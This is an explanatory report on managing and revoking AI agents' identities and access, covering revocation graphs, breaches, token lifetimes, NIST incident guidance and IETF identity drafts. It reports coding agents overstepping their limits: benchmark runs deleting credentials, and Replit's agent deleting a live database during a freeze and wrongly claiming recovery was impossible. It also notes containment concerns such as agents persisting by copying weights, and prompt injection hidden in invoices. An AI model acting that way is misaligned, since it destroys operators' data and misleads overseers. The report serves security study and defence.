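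VERA, the system that Liu and colleagues built, works out who should lose authority. It treats each agent as a point in a graph and each delegation as an arrow between two points. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path of arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point, such as the company. If the company withdraws one delegation e from the graph G, the agents that should lose authority are

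T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

where reach(G) is the set of agents that some path leads to, and the backslash means "except those in". In other words, VERA lists the agents with authority before and after the change, and revokes those that appear only in the earlier list.

The delegations in this example are:

- company → pay agent → translator → currency agent
- company → expenses agent → translator

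If the company withdraws only the pay agent's delegation to the translator, no agent should lose all its authority, because the delegation path through the expenses agent remains. A simpler system that cancels everything below the withdrawn delegation would wrongly cut off both the translator and the currency agent.

Systems can also revoke too little access. Suppose the translator worked only for the pay agent, and another firm ran the currency agent. If the company's revocation covered only its own systems, the translator would stop but the currency agent would keep working.

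A system can also fail to revoke access when two agents are retired at once. Withdrawing either the pay agent's or the expenses agent's delegation alone cuts off no agent, but withdrawing both leaves the translator and the currency agent with no source of authority. A system that works out each case separately and combines the results would therefore revoke nothing. Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 sets of simultaneous withdrawals on random graphs, and this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of them.

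They also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input, 20 times each, on LangGraph, a common framework for building agents. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one source of authority. They then simulated 1,960 single withdrawals. In 320 of these, an agent still had another valid source. VERA preserved that agent's access every time, while cancelling everything below the withdrawn delegation never did. Revocation limited to one organisation's systems missed an agent in all 880 cases where the effects crossed into another organisation.

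VERA's perfect score follows from its definition of the right answer, so the tests are more useful as evidence that an existing framework can record enough information to calculate that answer. The workflows were built for the experiment, so they don't show how often businesses share agents in this way. The calculation takes about 2 milliseconds for a graph of 2,000 agents, but checking the signed evidence takes nearly half a second.

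The rule that one surviving path is enough doesn't suit every situation. If the company requires both agents to approve the translator's work, losing either approval should stop it. If an attacker has taken over the translator, the company should revoke the translator itself, however many agents still vouch for it. Access also has to be calculated separately for each permission, so that the translator can lose access to complaints about pay while keeping access to receipts. VERA's records make this possible because they include the permission that each delegation covers. VERA doesn't notify services of a revocation, so a service that hasn't received the notice some other way will keep accepting the agent's requests.

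### Three breaches

In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that a Russian state group had been reading its corporate email. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) traces the attack to an old test environment. The attackers tried common passwords on a small number of accounts until they got into one that lacked multifactor authentication. They then took over an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. They created more applications and used the old one to grant the new ones a role that gave access to employees' mailboxes.

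The attackers got in through a weak password, then used the old application's standing access to get from a test system to corporate email. Disabling the test account after the break-in wouldn't have been enough to end their access, because the attackers' new applications could work without it. Microsoft says its current rules would require multifactor authentication if the same team set up the test environment today. That helps with new systems, but it wouldn't by itself find old applications that still have powerful permissions. Microsoft doesn't say whether the application had an owner or when anybody last needed it, so calling it "forgotten" is an inference, though a reasonable one.

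In October 2023, attackers stole credentials belonging to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, by breaking into its identity supplier, Okta. Cloudflare had a list of the credentials it needed to replace. In its public account of the incident, it says it failed to replace one access token and three service account credentials, out of thousands, because it mistakenly believed that nobody used them. In mid-November the attackers used stolen credentials to reach Cloudflare's internal wiki, bug database and source code. Cloudflare noticed them on November 23 and ended their access the next day. It found no effect on customer data or systems.

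If Cloudflare had been right that the credentials were unused, it could have cancelled them without disrupting anything. An unused credential can be more dangerous than one in regular use, because no legitimate user will notice something odd. The breach also shows that a 99% complete clean-up doesn't provide 99% of the protection, since an attacker needs only one working credential.

The Salesloft breach in August 2025 involved access that customers were still using. Salesloft owns Drift, an online chat tool that many businesses had connected to their customer records in Salesforce. Salesloft reported that attackers got into its GitHub account between March and June, then entered Drift's cloud environment and stole the OAuth tokens for customers' connections. From August 8 to 18, they used those tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's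 tokens on August 20. Google's security researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

Looking for forgotten accounts wouldn't have prevented the theft through Drift, because the connections were still in use. Narrower permissions would have reduced what the attackers could copy. Revoking every token at once ended their access through Drift, but they had also searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other systems. Cloudflare, one of the affected customers, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all. Revoking one set of credentials can therefore require revoking many others, including some at companies that never used the compromised product.

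### How long leaked keys keep working

GitGuardian reported in 2025 that 70% of the valid keys and passwords it had found in public code in 2022 still worked. Anybody could have copied these credentials, so their owners had a strong reason to cancel them. GitGuardian sells software for finding exposed credentials and profits from concern about leaks, but testing whether a key works is better evidence than asking companies whether they cancel their keys. The figure doesn't show how much damage the keys could do, since some may open abandoned hobby projects. Credentials in public code also aren't representative of those that businesses keep on private systems.

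A survey published in January 2026 by the Cloud Security Alliance and Oasis Security found that 78% of 383 respondents had no formal policy for creating or removing AI identities. Oasis sells software for managing non-human identities, so it benefits from a high number. Some respondents without a formal policy may still remove agents carefully or cover them under general rules for service accounts, and some with a policy may not follow it. The result suggests that most of these organisations haven't decided what should happen when an agent is no longer needed, but it doesn't measure how many unneeded agents still have access.

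### What should count as a departure

An employee's departure has a date, and several people know about it. For an agent, a company has to decide which events should end access and how much access each event should end.

An agent's permissions for a task should end when the task does. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe just-in-time provisioning, which grants access when a task needs it and removes it when the task is done. Under the stricter goal of zero standing privilege, the agent holds no access between tasks. Removing access on completion works well for Alice's expense claim, which is complete once the claims system accepts it. "Deal with pay complaints" never finishes, so the company would have to treat each complaint as a separate task and put a time limit on access in case the agent fails to close one. The agent's account can stay open between tasks.

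Changing an agent's model is more like transferring an employee to a new role than ending their employment. The account can continue, but the new model shouldn't automatically inherit all of the old one's permissions. Shajari extends this to changes in prompts, memory and learned skills, if they undermine the tests that justified the agent's authority. A new model for the pay agent could propose corrections but not send payments until it had passed a test on each timesheet format.

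A countdown should start when an agent loses its sponsor. If nobody takes over the pay agent within, say, 14 days, the company could limit it to reading and proposing corrections. The company could disable the agent's account after 30 days and delete it after a further 90. Each stage gives people who depend on the agent a chance to notice and take responsibility for it. An agent that can make large payments should have a much shorter deadline, because the department head who answers for it in the meantime may know little about it.

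Abnormal behaviour is the most urgent reason to cut off an agent's access, but also the least certain. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, and its monitoring software wrongly flags each of them once in 1,000 days on average. That produces about 365 false alarms a year. If attackers take over five agents a year and the software catches them all, only about one alarm in 74 is genuine. Suspending an agent in a way that somebody can quickly reverse is therefore more sensible than deleting it after every alarm, especially since an attacker could cause alarms on purpose to shut down a useful agent.

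Full suspension isn't always necessary. If a market crisis makes a trading agent's earlier tests irrelevant, Shajari's system could lower its trading limits, require human approval or let it only make recommendations. The agent itself hasn't changed in this example, which is a good reason not to rely only on events in its own record.

### Automatic expiry and outages

All these rules depend on somebody noticing an event. Automatic expiry avoids this by ending access unless somebody or something renews it, but it can also end access that people need. On December 6, 2018, millions of customers of the British mobile network O2 lost their data service for most of a day. Ericsson, which supplied the network software, identified an expired certificate as the main cause.

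Longer lifetimes can make such failures more likely. If a certificate lasts for years, the person who installed it may have left by the time it expires, and nobody may have practised replacing it. Software has to renew a one-hour token from the first day, so a fault in the renewal process shows up before anyone depends on the agent.

Very short token lifetimes make agents more dependent on the authorization server. Suppose the server fails for 10 minutes and agents renew each token only when it expires. With 5-minute tokens, every agent loses access during the failure. With 60-minute tokens, about one in six does. If agents instead renew halfway through a token's life, they all keep access through failures of up to 30 minutes with 60-minute tokens, but only 2.5 minutes with 5-minute tokens.

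Token lifetimes should therefore depend on what an agent can do. A 60-minute token is reasonable for an agent that reads delivery schedules, but an agent that sends payments should have a shorter-lived token or a live check, even if this occasionally delays a payment. Agents that run hospital equipment or a power network need a safe fallback, since losing access suddenly could be as dangerous as keeping it too long.

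Renewal also has to depend on whether the company still needs the agent. If software extends the pay agent's access every hour without checking whether the agent still has a sponsor and open work, the company has the outage risk of short-lived access and most of the security risk of permanent access. Tokens can renew automatically for a set period, such as three months, after which the sponsor has to confirm that the agent is still needed. A warning two weeks before that deadline would prevent most accidental shutdowns.

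### What NIST has published on agent incidents

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling agent incidents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, which the document calls "super intelligence agents", but may also apply to companies that use them.

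NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to build ways to quickly block, contain or terminate an agent, and to write a policy that automatically enforces set responses to particular situations. They recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, because it leaves less to clean up. They also advise mapping the ways an agent could persist after a shutdown, including by copying its model's weights. Their later practices cover collecting evidence, shutting down unwanted activity, and checking containment before the agent resumes work.

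The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Unauthorised financial transactions are one example. An action caused by hidden instructions from an attacker doesn't count, because the document regards it as instructed. If the pay agent sent salaries to the wrong bank account because of instructions hidden in an employee's complaint, the company would have a security incident but not a control incident.

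*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation by two NIST specialists, similarly separates attacks on AI systems from harm caused by their misuse or malfunction. NIST plans separate work on each. The distinction helps the company find the cause and prevent a repeat, but in the first few minutes the company won't know whether the agent is malfunctioning or following an attacker's instructions. It needs a shutdown procedure that works in either case.

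The decision to shut an agent down also depends on what else would stop. Saul recommends preparing a decision tree that shows which parts of a system the company can isolate without disrupting its operations, and the consequences of doing nothing. For the pay agent, the company might find that it can block payments immediately while still letting the agent read complaints. It could test this in a drill, which NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend, and measure how long each token and outside account keeps working.

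More general guidance is still to come. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists areas for future work. These include updating NIST's main incident response guide and clarifying who is responsible for what among model developers, the companies that deploy the models and the people who use them.

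## Does experience with service accounts predict what will happen with AI agents?

Many service accounts kept access they didn't need, lost their owners and went on working after their purpose had ended. The argument that AI agents will go the same way has four premises:

1. Service accounts decayed for structural reasons. They are cheap to create, no event marks their departure, their owners are far from their daily work, and removing them is risky.
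2. Persistent agents share those reasons.
3. The differences between agents and service accounts don't cancel the effect.
4. Most companies won't adopt the known remedies by default.

If all four are true, many agent identities will have too much access, no current owner and credentials that still work. Even a small share would be many, because Microsoft's product for managing agents has more than 50 million registrations, and 5% of those would be 2.5 million. The argument doesn't apply to temporary identities that a system deletes at the end of each session.

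### Why service accounts decayed

Government audits suggest that service accounts decay for reasons beyond some companies' carelessness, so even careful companies may have the same problem with agents. HSToday reports that an inspector general found 653 service accounts at US Citizenship and Immigration Services whose passwords nobody had changed in over a year, including 338 whose passwords were more than five years old. In *Active Directory Oversight Needs Improvement* (2018), the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) told the IRS's criminal investigation division to make service account passwords expire and to follow its naming rules. Both agencies already had policies on this, so a lack of guidance doesn't explain the neglect.

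An old password doesn't prove that an account has no owner or purpose, and auditors look for faults. The claim about causes also rests more on reasoning than on measurement. For example, nobody seems to have compared similar accounts with and without a fixed end date. But the reasoning is good, because people at careful companies have as much reason to leave old accounts alone as people at careless ones.

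### Whether agents share those causes

Agent identities are at least as easy to create as service accounts, since some platforms now create them automatically. Like service accounts, they have no natural end date unless their work does. A short-lived agent's credentials can keep working for years after it stops running, and NIST says not every organisation realises that such agents should have short-lived credentials.

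Many agents seem to have no owner. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that only 15% of the 445 IT and security professionals surveyed said more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, which appears to describe the survey that Aembit commissioned, reports that security, development, engineering and IT teams split responsibility for agents' access. In that survey, only 36% of organisations gave agents dedicated identities, 31% let agents run under a person's identity, and 12% were unsure of their own practice.

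Of the causes of problems with service accounts, the difficulty of removing them applies least to agents. Staff talk to many agents directly, so a company could suspend one for a day and quickly hear from the people who depend on it. This wouldn't work as well for an agent that runs in the background or serves only other agents.

NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* describes five old practices that are recurring with agents: sharing credentials with them, giving them static keys, granting them broad access, running them under local user accounts, and relying too much on human approval. The first three are familiar from service accounts. The problem with approvals is familiar from managing people, and NIST compares it to attacks in which someone sends so many sign-in prompts that the victim eventually accepts one.

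NIST drew these topics from public comments on its concept paper and from discussions with people working on agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses to the paper. These responses are a good basis for listing problems, but they don't measure how common the problems are, and people with a problem to report or a product to sell are probably more likely to respond. The post describes how organisations set agents up, so it can't show what happens to the agents' access over several years.

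Some measured evidence suggests that long-lived keys are returning. According to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), more than one in five organisations used cloud-hosted AI services as of September 2026. Nearly half of those using Google's Gemini had long-lived Gemini keys, compared with 17% of those using Amazon's Bedrock. These keys let software call a model, and many of the programs using them won't be agents. Still, companies are repeating the old habit of using long-lived keys in new systems, much more often with some suppliers than with others.

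The second premise therefore looks mostly right. Like service accounts, agents are easy to create, have no set end date and have owners who are not closely involved with them, but some agents will be easier to switch off.

### How often an agent might misuse a spare permission

A payroll program with an unneeded permission to delete records will probably never use it, because nothing in its code deletes records. The permission mostly matters if somebody steals the program's credentials. An agent chooses its own actions, so it may use an unneeded permission even without an attacker.

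Even a very small chance of this adds up. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of misusing a spare permission on each run, and makes 1,000 runs a day. The expected number of events in a year is

1/100,000 × 1,000 × 365 = 3.65

or about 3.7. If the runs are independent, the chance of getting through a year without an event is e^(−3.65), or less than 3%. Yet a company that tested the agent for a week would have a 93% chance of seeing nothing wrong. In practice the events would probably cluster, because a confusing instruction or a new model could affect many runs at once.

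Nobody knows how often agents take off-limits actions in real use, but two benchmarks show that the rate can be high when such an action is tempting. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on ordinary jobs in which some actions were off limits. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files, and an old settings file with the only copy of some live credentials. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but three of the four agents deleted the credentials.

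Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, agents overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs with the three more permissive products, depending on the product and the model. With OpenHands, which asks before continuing, the range was 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs with OpenHands and 27.7% with Claude Code, so the software around a model can matter more than the model.

These rates don't describe everyday work, because Qu and colleagues included a scenario only if a reckless script would break more of its rules than a cautious one. Every scenario therefore gave the agent an opportunity to break rules by acting recklessly. In a check of 50 runs, a person agreed with only about three-quarters of the violations the scoring software flagged. The results can still help judge the assumed rate of 1 in 100,000. If one run in 1,000 presents this kind of opportunity and the agent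 breaks a rule in 1% of those runs, the overall rate is exactly 1 in 100,000. If it breaks a rule in 27.7% of them, the company gets about 100 events a year instead of 3.7.

A follow-up paper, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found unrequested actions in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. That figure is even less suitable as an everyday rate, because SNARE deliberately steered its runs towards the scenarios that agents failed most often. The choice of agent software accounted for 56% of the variation and the choice of model for 21%. OpenHands running the model GLM-5 had the highest rate, 57.2%, although OpenHands had been the safest product in the earlier benchmark. Both benchmarks support the view that agent software matters a great deal, but their results differ on which software is safe.

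Telling an agent its limits can help keep it within them. In 76 paired scenarios with Claude Code, Qu and colleagues removed a statement of what the user had authorised, and the rate at which the agent exceeded its limits rose from 0% to 17.1% with one model and from 3.9% to 15.8% with another. The effect was only 2.6 percentage points in a larger test that also varied other features of the task. Removing a permission can stop even an agent that ignores its instructions.

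### Three accidents

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reports, from his posts at the time, that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and that a freeze on changes was in force. The agent told him he couldn't restore the data, but he did so himself. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its recovery tools, and building a mode in which the agent can only plan.

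The agent also said that it had panicked. This is weak evidence of why it acted, especially since it was wrong about the recovery. It is more useful to know that an agent doing development work could delete live data.

An accident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, also involved a forgotten credential. In April 2026, a coding agent found an access token on a user's machine and used it to delete the company's live database, hosted by the cloud provider Railway, in nine seconds. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports that, according to founder Jer Crane, PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could delete anything.

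Railway largely agrees about the token. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. A nightly script would have run for years without using that token, but the agent used it to delete a database while trying to fix something unrelated, which nobody had told it to do. Railway recovered the data and changed its programming interface so that customers can undo a deletion for 48 hours, as they already could in its dashboard.

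Amazon disputes the third case. In December 2025, AWS engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. According to The Standard, the Financial Times reported that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It says the event affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also says the Financial Times's report of a second event affecting AWS is entirely false. The Decoder quotes Amazon as saying it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved.

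Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment. But its explanation and the newspaper's can both be true, because a misconfigured role would have made the deletion possible and the agent could still have chosen it. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times also reported that AWS gave the tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it gives no figures.

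In other incidents, agents have reached systems that nobody had given them access to. NIST warns that this can happen even when an agent's authorization is strictly limited.

The three accidents suggest that agents will use excess access when they have it, but none is clear evidence of access that built up over time. Replit's agent and the PocketOS token seem to have had too much access from the start, and Amazon doesn't say when its role became misconfigured.

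The accidents also suggest one way agents might turn out better than service accounts. An unused permission on a service account can go unnoticed for years, but people notice a deleted database, and all three suppliers tightened their controls afterwards. Companies may therefore have a stronger reason to trim an agent's access. This applies mainly to conspicuous damage, because nothing breaks and nobody complains when an agent reads salary files it doesn't need. The third premise holds, but the difference affects the harm more clearly than the amount of excess access.

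### Whether new platforms will fix the problem

Customers tend to adopt known remedies slowly when they have to do it themselves. Datadog (2024) found that 62% of Google Cloud service accounts, 60% of AWS users and 46% of Microsoft Entra applications had an access key more than a year old. The figures in Datadog (2025) were 55%, 59% and 40%. Datadog sells security monitoring, but it measured these shares in customers' systems and didn't ask for opinions. ("AWS users" here means a type of account that either people or programs can use.)

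A protection against credential theft on cloud machines shows how much the supplier's choice of default matters. Google and Microsoft enforce their versions by default, whereas AWS customers historically had to turn theirs on for each machine. Datadog (2023) found it enforced on 21% of AWS machines, up from 7% a year earlier. A later edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* put the share at 32%, and *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) put it at about half, with older machines lagging behind. Progress was fairly fast, but about half of AWS machines still lacked the protection.

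The best objection to this argument is that agent platforms are new, so suppliers could require every agent to have an owner and an end date from the start. Service accounts spread before anybody had agreed on how to manage them, and adding expiry dates later could break programs that people relied on. Customers of an agent platform would hardly notice the requirement because they have never known anything else. A few suppliers could apply it to millions of agents at once, without persuading thousands of companies to change their habits.

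Defaults can also make things worse. Datadog reports that Microsoft's Azure creates resources for its AI services with long-lived keys by default. Older ways of connecting also often remain available. Railway already offered agents a connection with short-lived tokens, limited to projects that the user selects, but the agent at PocketOS used a token for an older interface.

Many agents also run outside the main platforms. In Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), a survey of 418 IT and security professionals, 82% said they had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year. They most often found these agents in internal automation and scripting environments, where a supplier's defaults may not apply.

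Organizations can also require an owner's name more easily than they can keep it current. Requiring an end date is more promising, because the agent will stop working on that date even if everyone has forgotten about it.

The fourth premise is therefore the weakest, because it describes what customers have done when they had a choice, and suppliers can remove that choice. Agreed standards might make this easier, but a supplier would still have to make the safe setting the default. If the largest platforms required both an end date and a real renewal by the owner, the prediction would probably fail for most agents on those platforms, but it would still be a good guide to agents that developers set up themselves.

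### Whether agents are more like employees

The history of service accounts may be too pessimistic a guide to AI agents if agents are more like employees. A business agent can have a job, a mailbox and a manager, and colleagues notice when its work gets worse. Running it costs money, so the finance department may ask whether the company still needs it. Companies could also extend their existing process for hiring, moving and removing workers to agents.

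The objection is partly right about agents with a visible job. The bill for model use is a particularly good reminder that the agent exists, and companies get no such bill for a service account. But an agent that has stopped working costs almost nothing, so the company loses this reminder when it should remove the agent's access.

The process for employees also fails often. HSToday reports that an inspector general's audit of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) found that 75% of the departed workers' accounts it examined stayed active after the person's last day. Since 2019, supervisors were supposed to schedule each removal for that day. Some of the accounts may have stayed open only briefly. Still, FEMA had a departure date, a named supervisor and a dedicated system, and an AI agent may have none of these.

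Otsuka and colleagues go further and argue that identity systems for humans cannot be extended to agents, because an agent can be copied and everything that defines it can change. That is a good reason to be careful about relying on an agent's past conduct as one would an employee's. It matters less for ending access, which requires a triggering event, an owner and a list of credentials. A company can end an agent's access as it would an employee's, but it has to set the leaving date itself.

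### Whether AI can review access continuously

AI agents could have AI reviewers, an advantage no service account had in the past. Unlike people, these reviewers wouldn't tire of long lists of permissions. An AI reviewer could compare an agent's permissions with its logs every night, read the code of the tools the agent uses, and ask the agent's owner about anything odd. It could also find agents whose owners have left. Daily reviews could succeed where reviews every six months failed.

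This could help a lot with permissions that are plainly unused, but less when the reviewer has to know what the company intends. Logs can show that nobody has used the year-end tax permission since January, but not whether the company will need it next January.

The reviewer's own mistakes also add up. If it checks 10,000 necessary permissions a day and wrongly removes one in 100,000, it causes about 37 failures a year. A company could tolerate this if the permissions were easy to restore, but after a few disruptive failures it might let the reviewer only suggest removals, which a person would then have to read.

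Companies already seem reluctant to let software decide. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey of 418 professionals, 38% said an action that exceeds an agent's scope requires human approval, 24% said they log it, and only 11% said they block it automatically. The reviewer would also need wide access, which makes it another powerful agent that somebody must own and limit. Continuous review is a serious reason to doubt the prediction, but so far the argument rests on what companies could do, without evidence that they have done it.

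### Whether the evidence exaggerates failure

Anyone who learned about agents only from newspapers and surveys would expect failure everywhere. Newspapers report deleted databases but not agents retired on time, and firms that sell protection for agents fund most of the surveys. Zenity funded the Cloud Security Alliance's survey of 445 professionals, Token Security funded the one of 418, and both sponsors helped write the questions.

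The Zenity survey found that 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions, and that 8% of respondents said their agents never do. Zenity's chief executive overstated this by calling such violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", which counts everyone who didn't answer "never". In the Token Security survey, 82% had discovered unknown agents and 68% felt confident about their visibility. The Alliance presents these findings as contradictory, but companies that search harder find more agents, and may then have good reason to feel confident.

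This objection undermines most of the percentages, so they can't reliably show what share of the world's agents lacks an owner. It is a weaker objection to the claim that poor management is common, because the government auditors had no product to sell and Datadog counted old keys instead of asking people about them. But these sources mostly cover service accounts. The only evidence on whether agents have owners comes from surveys of people's impressions, and persistent business agents are too new for anyone to have followed them for long.

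### Predictions that could be checked

The evidence best supports the prediction that agents will have more access than they need, because suppliers already report this and agents have used the excess access. The prediction that agents will end up without owners is plausible but less certain. The prediction that unneeded agents will stay active for years is the least tested.

Staff turnover gives a baseline for ownership. Median employee tenure in the United States was 3.9 years in January 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If people leave at a constant rate, the share of owners who are still at the company after two years is

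0.5^(2/3.9) ≈ 70%

Even if nobody reassigned any agents, about 70% would still have an owner at the company. A company that reassigns agents properly should have a much higher share. The other thresholds in this table are judgements.

| What to measure | If agents follow service accounts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents still active after two years whose named owner works at the company and has confirmed the role in the past year | Below 70% | Above 90% |
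| Permissions unused for 90 days, in the same agents over their first two years | The number rises for most agents | The number stays flat or falls |
| Agents idle for six months whose credentials still work | More than half | Fewer than one in ten |
| Credentials over a year old, where expiry is optional compared with where it is automatic | A large gap | A small gap, because customers turned expiry on themselves |
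| Attempts to act outside the task, with no attacker involved | More than 1 per 100,000 runs | None in 300,000 runs |

A company can check the last row fairly soon by logging both the attempts that its controls block and those that succeed. If it logged no attempts in 300,000 independent runs, it could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. An agent making 1,000 runs a day would reach 300,000 in ten months.

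The ownership test will take longer because the agents that companies registered when Microsoft's product launched in May 2026 won't be two years old until May 2028. Researchers should choose the agents now and keep counting any that are later deleted. Otherwise, the test would give companies no credit for promptly removing unneeded agents.

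## Proposals for agent identity standards

Proposed identity standards for AI agents are meant to establish up to four things: who the agent is, who is responsible for it, what it may do, and how an outsider can verify this information. The most developed proposals cover an agent's identity and permissions within a single company. They could also help companies retire agents on time and limit their access, but mostly through optional rules.

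Few of these proposals are finished standards. Much of the work happens at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes OAuth. Anyone can submit a proposal there as an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless it is updated or replaced. If an IETF working group adopts a draft, the group takes over its development, but the draft can still change a lot or fail. Industry groups also publish advice. For example, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), which is not a standard, sets out principles for companies that build or run agents.

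### Who the agent is

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) is the fullest attempt to build agent identity from existing standards. Kasselman, Lombardo and their four co-authors work at Defakto Security, Amazon Web Services, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, and most of these companies sell identity or security products that the approach would keep in use. In a presentation to the IETF, Kasselman and colleagues complained of a tendency to invent new "AI" protocols and argued for fixing gaps in existing standards instead.

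Kasselman and colleagues submitted their proposal as an individual draft, last revised on July 6, 2026. An IETF working group has since adopted it, and by September 9 a working-group draft had replaced the individual one. The proposal is still not a standard. The July version was intended as an informational document, which would not be a standard even after publication.

In that version, an agent is a workload that repeatedly consults a language model and uses tools until its task is done. Treating it this way lets Kasselman and colleagues combine three existing lines of work:

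- SPIFFE gives the running agent an identifier and a short-lived credential.
- WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), an IETF effort, generalises such identifiers and defines ways for a workload to sign individual requests.
- OAuth governs what the agent may access, either for a user or for itself.

A SPIFFE identifier, such as `spiffe://company.example/expenses-agent`, looks like a web address. The first part names the trust domain and the rest names the workload. Each agent must have exactly one primary identifier, which should stay the same as long as the workload identity exists.

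This leaves open whether a thousand copies of the expenses agent count as one workload or a thousand. Either way, the copies could be distinguished by giving each its own key.

### How one agent gets its credentials

Suppose a new copy of Alice's expenses agent starts at nine on Monday to claim back a trip. Under the July version, the company could issue its credentials like this:

1. The company's systems start the agent on a server. It has an assigned identifier but can't prove it yet.
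2. A provisioning service examines the process. It might check which machine the process is on, whether the software matches an approved version, and which system launched it.
3. If the process passes, the service issues a certificate that ties a new key to the agent's identifier. The company might let it last one hour.
4. Alice signs in to the authorization server, preferably with a passkey, and approves access to the claims system.
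5. The agent swaps the resulting code for an access token, using its certificate instead of a stored secret to prove which agent it is, and files the claim.
6. Before ten o'clock, the provisioning service repeats its checks and renews the certificate.

The main fields of the token would be:

```
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "client_id": "spiffe://company.example/expenses-agent",
  "aud": "claims-system",
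  "scope": "claims:file"
}
```

The subject is Alice and the client is the agent. The claims system must take both into account, so the agent remains identifiable alongside Alice. But these fields identify only one agent. If the receipts agent does part of the work, the company still needs token exchange or Transaction Tokens to pass on the earlier context.

Kasselman and colleagues prohibit exposing any of these credentials to the language model. The surrounding software holds them, so text hidden in a hotel invoice can't make the model reveal a key, though it could still lead the agent to misuse one.

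Kasselman and colleagues also do not count a click in a chat window as authorization. If the agent needs Alice's approval for a larger claim, the authorization server has to grant the authorization, perhaps after sending a notification to her phone. They concede that the existing protocol for such notifications is poorly suited to an agent that needs approval halfway through a task.

The last step matters most for an agent's lifecycle because the company re-examines the agent each time its certificate is renewed. Kasselman and colleagues allow these checks to cover the agent's configuration and statements from its operator, so a company could refuse renewal if somebody had changed the agent's instructions without approval or if its sponsor had left. If certificates lasted one hour, an agent whose sponsor had left would lose the ability to prove its identity within about an hour of the registry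 recording the departure, although access tokens it already held could last longer.

Kasselman and colleagues let each company choose which checks to use, so a service that checks only the software and the machine would keep renewing a forgotten agent's certificate. No credential would be more than an hour old, and an audit that looked for old credentials would not flag the agent.

Automatic renewal reduces the risk of outages from expired credentials, but a long failure of the provisioning service would still stop every agent that depends on it. Kasselman and colleagues therefore go too far when they also argue that automatic renewal removes this risk.

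Their rules on withdrawing access have a similar gap, because services don't have to subscribe to revocation notices, for instance through Shared Signals. A service that does receive a notice must enforce the revocation without undue delay and stop relying on saved decisions. The logging rules are stricter and require companies to keep tamper-evident records of authorization decisions and any later changes to access.

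### Who stands behind it

The identifier in Alice's token shows which organisation's system issued it but doesn't name the sponsor. An administrator inside the company can look up the sponsor in a registry, but a hotel that receives a request from the agent can't.

Legal-entity identifiers could partly answer the hotel's question. Companies that trade in financial markets already use the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees the system, also supports a digitally signed version that can show that somebody holds a particular role at a company. If companies extended this to agents, the hotel could verify that the expenses agent belongs to Alice's employer. It would then know whom to invoice or sue, but not which manager to call. The method would be little help with an agent like MJ Rathbun, whose anonymous operator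 was running a personal experiment.

Both individuals and companies can use decentralised identifiers (DIDs). A DID leads to a document containing public keys, and its holder can create the DID without asking a central registry. A DID is more useful with a verifiable credential, a signed statement about the holder. Alice's employer might sign the statement "this agent may request invoices for our staff until Friday". The agent would show it to the hotel and sign a fresh random number to prove it holds the matching private key. The hotel would then check both signatures, the expiry date and whether the employer had cancelled the credential.

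A DID alone proves only that the same keyholder has come back, and one person can make thousands of DIDs, so the hotel has to trust whoever signed the credential. SpruceID, which builds software for such credentials, therefore proposed to NIST a delegation chain that ends with a responsible legal person (*Comments on Concept Paper*, 2026). It also recommended a persistent identity with short-lived permissions, much like the compromise that Surapani and colleagues favour.

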